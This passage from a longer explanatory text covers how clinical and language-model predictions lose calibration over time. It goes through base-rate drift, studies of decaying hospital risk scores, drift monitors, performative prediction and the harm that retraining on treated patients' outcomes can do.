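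Suppose the base rate falls from 20% to 10%. The effect is easiest to work out in odds, meaning the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, is a multiplication:

$$\text{odds given the evidence} = \text{base-rate odds} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common this set of answers is among ill patients than among well ones. Drift in the base rate, by definition, leaves it alone. In the training data the base-rate odds were 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. A patient whom the adviser puts at 50% has odds of 1, so the strength of the evidence must be 4. The base-rate odds are now 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which makes the patient's odds 4/9 and the true risk

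$$\frac{4/9}{1 + 4/9} = \frac{4}{13} \approx 31\%$$

The adviser still returns 50%, because the old base rate is built into its weights. In a simple risk score it sits in the constant $w_0$, and anyone who knew the new rate could correct every estimate by lowering $w_0$ by 0.81, the natural logarithm of 9/4. The next 4,000 patients look like this:

| Adviser's estimate | Patients | Ill | True risk |
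|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,625 | 60 | 2% |
| 20% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 50% | 325 | 100 | 31% |
| 80% | 250 | 160 | 64% |

Every patient's odds have shrunk by the same factor, 4/9, so their order hasn't changed and the AUC is still 0.85. The ECE has gone from zero to 0.063. The Brier score has improved from 0.10 to 0.07, because rare events are easier to score well on (giving everyone 10% would now score 0.09). A developer watching only the AUC would notice nothing, and one watching only the Brier score would think the adviser was getting better.

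No recommendation in this table changes, because 31% is still just above the clinic's 30% threshold. But a real adviser also returns estimates between those in the table, and every estimate from 30% to 49% now corresponds to a true risk below 30%. The clinic would refer all of those patients against its own rule.

A change in the mix of patients does no harm to calibration if the adviser's estimates are right for every kind of patient, but many advisers are right only on average. Suppose that half the patients given a 20% risk are older, with a true risk of 30%, and half are younger, with a true risk of 10%. The reliability table will look perfect until the share of older patients rises, for example because a retirement home opens nearby. A change in the mix can also lower the AUC without making any estimate wrong, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. *There is no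 such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models of cardiovascular risk whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the data used to develop them to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of the fall seems to have come from the new patients being more alike.

Drift in the link between inputs and outcomes can ruin a model's ranking as well as its calibration. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports on models that predict which callers will hang up. During the study, staff became more skilled and managers adjusted staffing. The simplest models from the earliest phase had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 on calls from the latest phase, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

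Changes in the links between individual factors and an outcome can also partly cancel out. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examines a register of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, in which 22 associations between a single factor and death differed significantly between eras. A model fitted to earlier patients still ranked later ones by risk about as well as before, and the spread of its estimates stayed about right, but its estimates of the risk of death had become too high overall. In the study's terms, this is level drift, which a new baseline risk corrects, as opposed to structural drift, which requires a new model.

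### Measured decay in medicine

Much of the early evidence comes from American hospitals for military veterans. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) compared seven kinds of model that predict whether hospital patients will develop sudden kidney damage. Davis built the models from 2003 admissions and tested them through 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the AUC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients who developed the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Davis linked the growing overestimates to this fall. The models began to differ where the relationship between patients' data and kidney damage had changed. Random forests and neural networks, which can fit more complicated patterns, drifted less than ordinary regression formulas.

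If only the base rate had changed, a fall of that size would mean that a patient whom the model put at 20% had a true risk of about 16.5%, which affects decisions only near a threshold. The error was much larger for EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested it on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average estimate was 5.6% and the observed death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the average estimate had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Estimates rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably reduced deaths. The AUC showed no systematic decline.

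A more recent paper, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration computes weekly for more than five million people. The score estimates the chance that a patient will go into hospital or die within 90 days, using a formula fitted to 2016 records. There was no significant drift up to 2018. In 2020, during the pandemic, the average estimate was 3.7%, the same as in 2016, but the observed rate had fallen from 3.76% to 2.97%, perhaps partly because people stayed away from hospitals. The AUC was stable, and the estimates became less accurate mainly for the patients with the highest scores, whom doctors most need to identify. Of the patients in the top tenth, 18.3% went into hospital or died in the first year, against 14.3% in the last, and the estimated increase in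 false alarms was 18,288.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Besides the AUC, the study reports the calibration slope, which shows whether the spread of the estimates is right. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the estimates are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that estimates a risk near 100% for patients when only 75% of them have the outcome.

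| What the system estimates | AUC: before use, first 6 months, later | Slope: before use, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnoses in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Taken on its own, a slope of 0.71 means that patients given 90% have a true risk of about 83%, and patients given 10% a true risk of about 17%. In three of the systems, calibration worsened before ranking did. In the scan system, AUC clearly dropped early, while the change in slope was still within the margin of error. The base rate moved by less than one percentage point in each system, so it can't explain much of these changes. The decline in calibration was most closely associated with missing inputs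 and late data, such as laboratory values that had not arrived when the software computed its estimate. The study has a single author and does not name the systems, which makes it hard for others to check.

Other studies also find that calibration worsens over time, but at different rates. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to survey data up to 2024. The model's AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850 and its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.035, and by the end 79 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three models of surgical outcomes, each updated automatically when its calibration slipped. From 2014 to 2023 the mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*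 found an ECE of 0.052 for a model that was never retrained and 0.031 for one retrained every week. Weekly retraining is feasible there because an emergency department soon knows whether it admitted a child.

How long a model stays calibrated therefore varies. The veterans' score was stable for two years until the pandemic, while the ward system lost calibration within six months, with no such shock to explain it.

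### Language models after their training data ends

A language model's training data stops at a cutoff date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of nine models' probabilities before and after their cutoffs, using several hundred yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that resolved after their own cutoffs, the two scored 0.23 and 0.21 respectively, not far below the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

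A model can partly recall the answer to a question about an event in its training data, so the gap between old and new questions does not show a loss of forecasting skill. But a developer who checks calibration on old questions will overestimate how well calibrated the model is. Telling the models to use only information from before January 2023 shrank the gap by just 48%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that published training cutoffs are unreliable, and that a model's data may run a few months past the stated date.

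The decline seems to continue after the cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) describes a test generated from each day's news, on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell over time by an average of 21.55%. Those models are now old, but all nine recent models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) also did worse on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The gap was 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 24 for Grok 4.7. However, the test has only 56 puzzles from after the cutoff, only the three largest gaps exceed twice their standard error, and the newer puzzles may be harder.

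People taking advice would benefit if the model were less confident about things that may have changed. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six small, freely downloadable models on 1,342 facts with known dates of change, such as who coaches a team or runs a government. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a model with data up to September 2022 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left long before. The models were as fluent and confident about outdated facts as about current ones. Standard methods that use a model's uncertainty to catch wrong answers performed close to chance at spotting outdated facts, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.57.

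The researchers then trained a detector on the models' internal activity, and it scored 0.83 to 0.95 on facts that were not in its training data. The models' weights can't contain events that happened after the models were trained, so the detector presumably picks up something that correlates with change. But to train it, the researchers needed a database of which facts had changed, which is itself a record of outcomes.

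*HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models check whether citations are genuine, and they do worse on recent papers. A recent training cutoff was necessary for good results but not sufficient, and the larger differences appeared to come from how developers had trained the models to answer "I don't know". Telling models to be calibrated is not enough either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gave five leading models questions from prediction markets with explicit instructions to be calibrated, and they were not.

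### What retrieval repairs

Many chatbots now search for current documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval. Retrieval works well for correcting outdated facts. A chatbot that retrieves this season's team page will name the right coach, and one that retrieves a new guideline can stop recommending a drug that doctors have abandoned.

Retrieval can even correct an outdated base rate. If a model retrieves a public health bulletin showing that the illness has become half as common, it can in principle do the sum above and lower its estimate from 50% to 31%. But no bulletin contains the illness rate among the patients whom this adviser put at 50%, and without that rate nobody can tell whether the adviser's estimates are right. Documents on headaches also don't record whether the people whom a chatbot told to wait a week were better by the end of it. If the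 clinic followed up its patients and filed the results, the adviser could retrieve those too, but it would then be relying on the follow-up to check its estimates.

The evidence on forecasting also suggests limits. In the daily news test, recent articles improved the models' accuracy, but it still declined over time.

### Watching the inputs

Outcomes arrive slowly and are often missing, so several groups have tried to detect drift from what the software does record. The most common approach compares recent cases with older ones. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version, with 200 reference cases and 200 recent ones. It transforms the data so that differences in spread and shape also affect the averages, then measures the distance between the two groups' averages. Next it shuffles all 400 cases, splits them at random into two new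 groups and measures the distance again, repeating this 999 times. If random splits almost never produce a distance as large as the original one, the monitor raises an alarm.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, applied a test of this family to a model that predicts hospital deaths, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared the outputs of a classifier trained on the older data rather than the raw records. The test detected differences in patients' age, in where they had come from, and in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After the changes in blood testing, the model was noticeably worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk of death. The drift test did not detect a switch at two hospitals to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use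 to detect heart damage. It missed the pandemic when comparing whole periods, but detected it in April 2020 with a moving 14-day window. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also found that detection depends heavily on the number of cases and the patients' characteristics.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the adviser has not got worse. Badea and colleagues showed this with two models that read chest X-rays. They altered the models' internal representation of each image only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the internal representation raised an alarm in all six of these experiments, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Across 30 kinds of image change, such as blur or lower contrast, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average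 shift in the output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, but the internal monitor better predicted a fall in AUC. Neither X-ray model met the researchers' own quality standard on the new images, so the experiment tests the monitors, not clinical harm.

Calibration can also worsen without setting off an alarm. The average output of the veterans' score was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the true rate fell by a fifth. At cardiac surgery units, the average EuroSCORE estimate moved in the opposite direction from the death rate. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a case where neither the inputs nor the outcome rate changed significantly between the original patients and a later group, and the AUC was a good 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58. The later group had only 152 patients, too few to reveal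 modest changes in the inputs, but the uncertainty range for the slope was still well below 1, at 0.45 to 0.79.

Simple records of how the software is running may be as useful as statistical tests. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late inputs rose before or alongside the loss of calibration, and the software could count them as it made each estimate. Changes in patients' demographics had only weak and inconsistent associations with that loss.

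### Estimating accuracy from the adviser's own confidence

Another approach is to estimate how often the adviser is right from its own probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average over a group of patients equals the share who are ill. In the training data, the 800 patients above the clinic's threshold had an average estimate of 65%, and 65% of them were ill. After the base rate fell, the 575 patients above the threshold had an average estimate of 63%, but only 45% were ill. A clinic that relied on the adviser's estimates would conclude that the quality of its referrals had barely changed.

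*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a better method. Suppose a model got 86% of old, labelled cases right. The method finds the confidence level that 86% of those cases exceeded. If only 80% of new cases exceed that level, it estimates that the model is now 80% accurate. On most of the image and text datasets tested, the estimate was off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the model's confidence was often off by around ten. But when the new images contained subtypes absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar category, the average error rose to between 7 and 18 points. An adviser faces the same difficulty with a disease new to the district.

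The approach also relies on wrong answers tending to come with lower confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), language models stated higher confidence in answers they had made up than in any other type of answer, averaging 0.84 before they reasoned about the question and 0.76 afterwards.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work in general, even with unlimited labelled data from the old conditions and unlimited unlabelled data from the new ones. The accuracy of an arbitrary model on the new cases can be worked out only if these data, together with assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible link between evidence and outcome. Suppose two different links both fit the data, and a model predicts "ill" exactly where the first link gives the higher risk. The model is more accurate if the first link is true than if the second is, but the data are the same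 either way, so no method can give the right accuracy in both cases.

For example, after the change the clinic's software records only that it estimated a 5% chance of illness for 2,625 patients, 20% for 800, 50% for 325 and 80% for 250. These counts fit if the base rate has fallen to 10%, in which case 45% of the patients above the threshold are ill. They fit equally well if fewer patients with worrying symptoms are coming in and every estimate is still right, in which case 63% are ill. More records like these, without outcomes, would not help to decide between the two explanations.

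Someone willing to assume that only the base rate has changed can go surprisingly far. In the training data, 65% of ill patients and 8.75% of well ones got estimates above the threshold. Now 14.375% of all patients do. If the new base rate is $r$, then

$$0.65\,r + 0.0875\,(1 - r) = 0.14375$$

which gives $r = 10\%$, exactly right, without a single diagnosis. The clinic could then correct every estimate. But if the mix of patients was what had changed, the true rate would be about 16%, and the same correction would turn accurate estimates of 50% into wrong ones of 31%. The records don't show which assumption to make, so the clinic has to find that out some other way, perhaps by asking whether a local practice has closed or an epidemic has ended.

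| What has changed | Test for changed inputs | Average of the adviser's own estimates | Base rate worked out from the mix of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases seen | Alarm, even if every estimate is still right | Right, if the estimates are right for every kind of patient | Wrong |
| Base rate | Alarm, given enough cases, but without the cause | Too high if illness is rarer, too low if it is commoner | Right |
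| Link only, with the same mix of patients | No alarm | No change, so it misses the drift | No change, so it misses the drift |

The new infection that raises the risk from 22% to 35% belongs in the last row if the same number of such patients come in as before, because the software's records then stay the same. In practice, an outbreak would probably also bring in more patients, or different ones, which an input test might detect. That is a good reason to run the test, although it would detect the change in patients and not the higher risk.

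A modest number of outcomes can show whether an adviser's estimates are still calibrated, which unlabelled records cannot, however many there are. Suppose the clinic follows up 100 of the patients whom the adviser puts at 22%. The standard error of the observed share would be about 4 percentage points, which is enough to tell 22% from 35%. Checking the whole range of estimates takes more patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, which at a base rate of 10% means following 1,000 to 2,000 patients. In Kopanitsa's systems, outcomes took one to three days to arrive for deterioration on a ward and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. An input alarm is probably most valuable as a reason to start following patients up early. However, where the advice has already changed what happened to patients, even a complete set of diagnoses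 can mislead.

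## When advice changes the outcome it is judged by

So far the clinic's adviser has estimated whether a patient is already ill, and nothing a doctor does afterwards can change that fact. Many medical scores estimate something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a patient will die or return to hospital within a month. Doctors consult those scores because they hope to change the outcome. If they succeed, the recorded outcome is partly a result of the score.

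Suppose the clinic adds an estimate like this of the chance that a patient will fall seriously ill in the next month. Doctors start a preventive treatment whenever the estimate is at least 30%, and a nurse checks on every patient a month later, so every outcome is known.

### Advice that prevents what it predicts

Suppose the adviser estimates a 40% risk of illness for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them would in fact fall ill without treatment. Since 40% is above the threshold for treatment, the doctors treat all 100, which prevents half of the illnesses. The records therefore show 20 patients ill. When the developer retrains the adviser on these records, its estimate for such patients drops to 20%, which is below the threshold. The doctors stop treating such patients, and 40 of the next 100 fall ill.

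| Round | Estimate | Treatment | Ill, out of 100 | Estimate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 20% |

Each new estimate accurately summarizes the previous round but is 20 percentage points off for the round in which doctors use it. On average, 30 patients in 100 fall ill, compared with 20 if the developer had left the adviser unchanged. Retraining more often only shortens the rounds. Training on all records to date instead of only the latest batch brings the estimate close to 30%, but treatment still switches on and off as the estimate crosses the threshold.

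The frozen adviser would have looked bad, though. It estimates a 40% risk, but 20% of these patients fall ill. A fall in the base rate produces the same pattern, and the usual remedy for that is to lower the estimates. Here no estimate can be calibrated, because 20% of the patients fall ill if the estimate is 30% or more, and 40% fall ill if it is lower.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a medical model and the treatment it prompts are at preventing an outcome, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone,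 the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning is counted as a false alarm.

This effect complicates the evidence on drift. Missing and late data seem to explain much of the decline in the ward deterioration system that Kopanitsa followed, but doctors who acted successfully on its warnings would also have worsened its measured ranking and calibration.

### Advice that makes itself true

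Balcarcel and colleagues also give another hypothetical example, this time of the opposite case. ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is scarce and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance for a patient with failing lungs and an earlier stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO from this patient and all similar ones. None has survived by the next retraining, so the model's estimate falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved a great deal in the meantime, but the hospital has no records of such patients using it.

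Retraining here settles on a false answer that every new record confirms, rather than swinging back and forth. If all 100 such patients die after a survival estimate of 9%, the adviser's Brier score is 0.008, which is close to perfect. Suppose that 30 of the 100 would survive with current equipment. An adviser whose estimate of 30% got them onto the machine would have a Brier score of 0.21. Someone choosing between the two advisers by Brier score would pick the first, under which 30 more patients die.

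A prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a high predicted chance of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. A bank may charge more interest to an applicant it thinks is likely to default, which makes default more likely. A chatbot could have a similar effect if it told a student she would probably fail and she then stopped revising.

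### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put both cases into one theory. Ordinary machine learning looks for the weights $\theta$ with the smallest average loss on cases from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with weights $\theta$. At the clinic, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ contains 20% illness among the patients in question if $\theta$ puts them at 30% or more, and 40% illness otherwise. The average loss of a deployed model, which the paper calls its performative risk, is

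$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

where $Z$ is a case with its outcome, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The weights appear twice, since they determine both the estimates and the cases on which the estimates are scored. Retraining takes only the estimates into account:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

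Retraining picks the weights that would have done best on the cases the old weights produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same weights, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

A toy example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. A coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody predicts anything, and 2 percentage points more often for every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A model that predicts 70% therefore makes the true rate 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%, and after a few more rounds both settle at 75%. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated. But a prediction of 83% would make the true rate about 77% and have a slightly better Brier score, 0.183 against 0.188. That prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and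 so easier to predict. Once a model's effects count towards its score, training for accuracy can reward influence over the outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the cases, with the allowed size depending on the loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the cases can shift per unit of change in the weights, $\gamma$ the minimum curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights move away from the best ones, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. In some examples that don't meet this condition, retraining alternates forever. The clinic's threshold breaks the condition however mild the treatment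 is, because moving an estimate from 29.9% to 30.1% changes the care of every patient in the group.

If the doctors responded more gradually, retraining would converge, but perhaps not to a good outcome. Say they treat 40% of the patients when the estimate is 40%, 20% when it is 20%, and so on, choosing patients at random. The first round then produces 32 illnesses, the next 33.6, and the estimate soon settles at 33.3%. This estimate is calibrated, and further retraining will not change it. Yet about 33 patients in 100 fall ill, more than the average of 30 under the alternating cycle and far more than the 20 if the doctors treated everyone.

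A stable model is close to an optimal one when the model has a weak effect on the cases and the loss is sharply curved. Otherwise it can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They give conditions under which a developer can minimise performative risk directly, but doing so requires knowing how people will respond to models nobody has deployed. Researchers have tried methods that explore by deploying different models, and plug-in methods that rely on an estimate of the response (*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, 2026). *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves that the more a model changes the data it learns from, the harder it is to generalise from them, although repeated deployments can help a developer estimate the change.

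An optimal model isn't necessarily good for the people it advises, because it is optimal only for the loss the developer chose. With squared error, the best estimate for the clinic's 100 patients is 30%, the lowest that still gets them treated. It has a performative risk of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for an estimate of 40%. For the patients denied the oxygen machine, the best estimate is 0%. Putting deaths into the loss instead would change that estimate, but only if the developer knew that some of those patients would have lived with the machine.

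### When a better score means harm

Hospitals often check a model after deployment by recalculating its AUC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the AUC can rise because patients are dying. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who gain nothing from it.

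The effect on the AUC is easier to see with invented numbers. Of 100 patients with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with it and 20 without it. The table compares this with a version of the clinic example in which nobody used to get preventive treatment. Now 100 patients at 40% risk get it, and 100 at 10% risk still don't.

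| | Result before, per 200 patients | Result after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy withheld from fast tumours | 100 survive | 80 survive | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Prevention for high-risk patients | 50 fall ill | 30 fall ill | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The harmful change widened the gap between the two groups of patients, and the helpful one narrowed it. Because the AUC measures only this gap, a hospital that kept the model whose AUC rose and withdrew the other would keep the harmful model and lose the helpful one.

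An earlier version, which van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title, explains how to interpret such changes. A falling AUC is a sign of benefit if nobody was treated before and doctors start treating high-risk patients, but a sign of harm if everyone was treated before and doctors now treat only high-risk patients. Interpreting the change therefore requires knowing what doctors did before they had the model. The results assume a model with a single yes-or-no input, an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, and an unchanged mix of patients, conditions that real hospitals rarely meet. But the researchers' simulations, with ordinary sizes of treatment effect, produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

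They also proved, in the same setting, that a model calibrated on the old records and still calibrated after deployment has not helped anyone decide. This doesn't apply to the coin model that settled at 75%, because it was not calibrated before deployment. If 40% of a group fell ill before doctors saw the score and 40% still do, then either the doctors changed nothing or the change made no difference. A hospital therefore should not take steady calibration as proof that a score is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring deployed models focused on predictive performance.

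### How much damage retraining might do

The best-known estimate comes from Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, who in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated the use of models on records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. For a model that predicts death, they divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They took a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted and changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if the alert had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records. They always set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so a worse model produced more false alarms.

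After one retraining, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm. An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), shows that these are relative falls. When only 5% of correct alerts saved a patient, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The model then raised alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors, up from 56. After two or three rounds, further retraining made little difference, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

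The 39% is probably too pessimistic as a typical figure. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 (a fifth) when 5% of correct alerts saved a patient, and to 0.41 (just under a third) when half did. The simulation also assumed 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. Because the model must still catch 90% of deaths, deaths among patients who look healthy lower its threshold and add false alarms. But Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs the model even with little or no neglect.

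One model can also spoil the data for another. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. The team simulated a model that warns of kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the training data. The new model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%, although its AUC barely changed. When two models ran at once, acting on one estimate changed the patient's condition and made the other estimate out of date, which cut accuracy by 1% to 28%. The study acknowledges that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model's recommendations or how often this will help. The simulation shows what could happen under a range of assumptions, so a hospital can't use it to tell how much of its own model's decline is due to this effect.

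### Correcting the records, and what that assumes

The simplest remedy is to record who got treatment. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the New York hospital system's statement about the study, recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients affected by predictions. A developer can then leave the treated patients out when retraining, or add an input that marks them. Vaid and colleagues tried both, and neither fully restored performance. Leaving out treated patients removes many high-risk patients, and the models tended to rely too heavily on the extra input.

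Treated and untreated patients also differ in ways the records may miss. Suppose 50 of the clinic's 100 patients at 40% risk look grey and short of breath, which the form doesn't record. Without treatment, 60% of these patients would fall ill, as would 20% of the other 50. The doctors follow the advice only for the patients who look unwell, and the treatment halves their risk, so 15 of them fall ill, along with 10 of the untreated. If the developer leaves out the treated patients, the adviser estimates the risk at 20% and the treatment stops. If the developer marks them as treated instead, treatment appears to raise the risk from 20% to 30%.

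A more thorough remedy is to estimate what would have happened without treatment, which statisticians call a counterfactual. *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success* (Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) urged this in reply to Lenert and colleagues. One way to do it is inverse probability weighting. Suppose the doctors' notes do mention shortness of breath, and the doctors treat 40 of the 50 breathless patients and 10 of the 50 others. Of the 10 untreated breathless patients, 6 fall ill, and of the 40 untreated others, 8 do. The raw rate among untreated patients is 14 out of 50, or 28%, just under the threshold. But only a fifth of the breathless patients went untreated, so each of those 10 should count five times. Four fifths of the others went untreated, so each of those 40 should count 1.25 times. The weighted total is 40 ill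 out of 100, which is the right answer.

Like judging an adviser from selectively recorded outcomes, this requires that the notes record everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. If the doctors also relied on something they never wrote down, the weights will be wrong, and developers won't be able to tell from the data. If the doctors had followed the advice for all 100, there would be no untreated patients to weight, so the method has the least data to use where people trust the adviser most. Developers can avoid relying on doctors' choices by learning from cases in which the clinic withheld the advice at random.

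An adviser corrected in this way will keep estimating a 40% risk while 20% of patients fall ill. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), show that, under their assumptions, such a model is stable under retraining but doesn't minimise performative risk. Someone who compares its estimates with the raw outcomes will conclude that they are too high and may recalibrate the model, which would restart the cycle. The fair comparison is with the weighted outcomes of untreated patients.

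The untreated risk is also not always what a doctor needs. It would not have helped in the radiotherapy example, where the patients with the worse outlook were the ones who benefited. For decisions like that, both Balcarcel and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues favour models that give a separate estimate for each treatment. The data for these models should ideally come from randomised trials, and ordinary records are adequate only under the assumptions above.

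Developers can also train the new model with the old model's estimate as an extra input, so that it learns how outcomes depend on that estimate. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found in simulations that this can greatly improve accuracy. But the developer must then decide which estimate the new model should give, and choosing the one that will prove most accurate can lead to too much or too little treatment. For the patients denied the oxygen machine, a model trained this way would learn that an estimate of 0% is always right.

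Running the adviser without showing anyone its output avoids the problem for a while. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment, which hospitals can use to check a model locally before it affects care. The check ends when doctors start to see the estimates, and detecting a real decline in the model's performance then depends on what else has changed. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* ranks four situations by difficulty. The easiest is an alert that introduces a treatment nobody received before. The hardest is one in which some patients lose a treatment they would previously have had, while others gain it for reasons unrelated to the alert, such as a new standard of care.

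All these corrections depend on knowing what people did after getting the advice. A hospital can usually find out from its own prescriptions and orders. If a chatbot tells someone to see a doctor, its developer mostly can't tell whether they went, so a later message saying they feel fine could mean that the advice worked or that they never needed it.

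## What advisers learn from users' reactions

A developer can find out immediately whether a user liked being told to see a doctor, even if it cannot tell whether the user went. A thumbs-up takes a second to give, costs almost nothing to collect and refers to a single answer. Search engines and recommendation systems have long learned from clicks, and chatbot companies can learn from users' reactions in a similar way.

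### Ratings, copies and complaints

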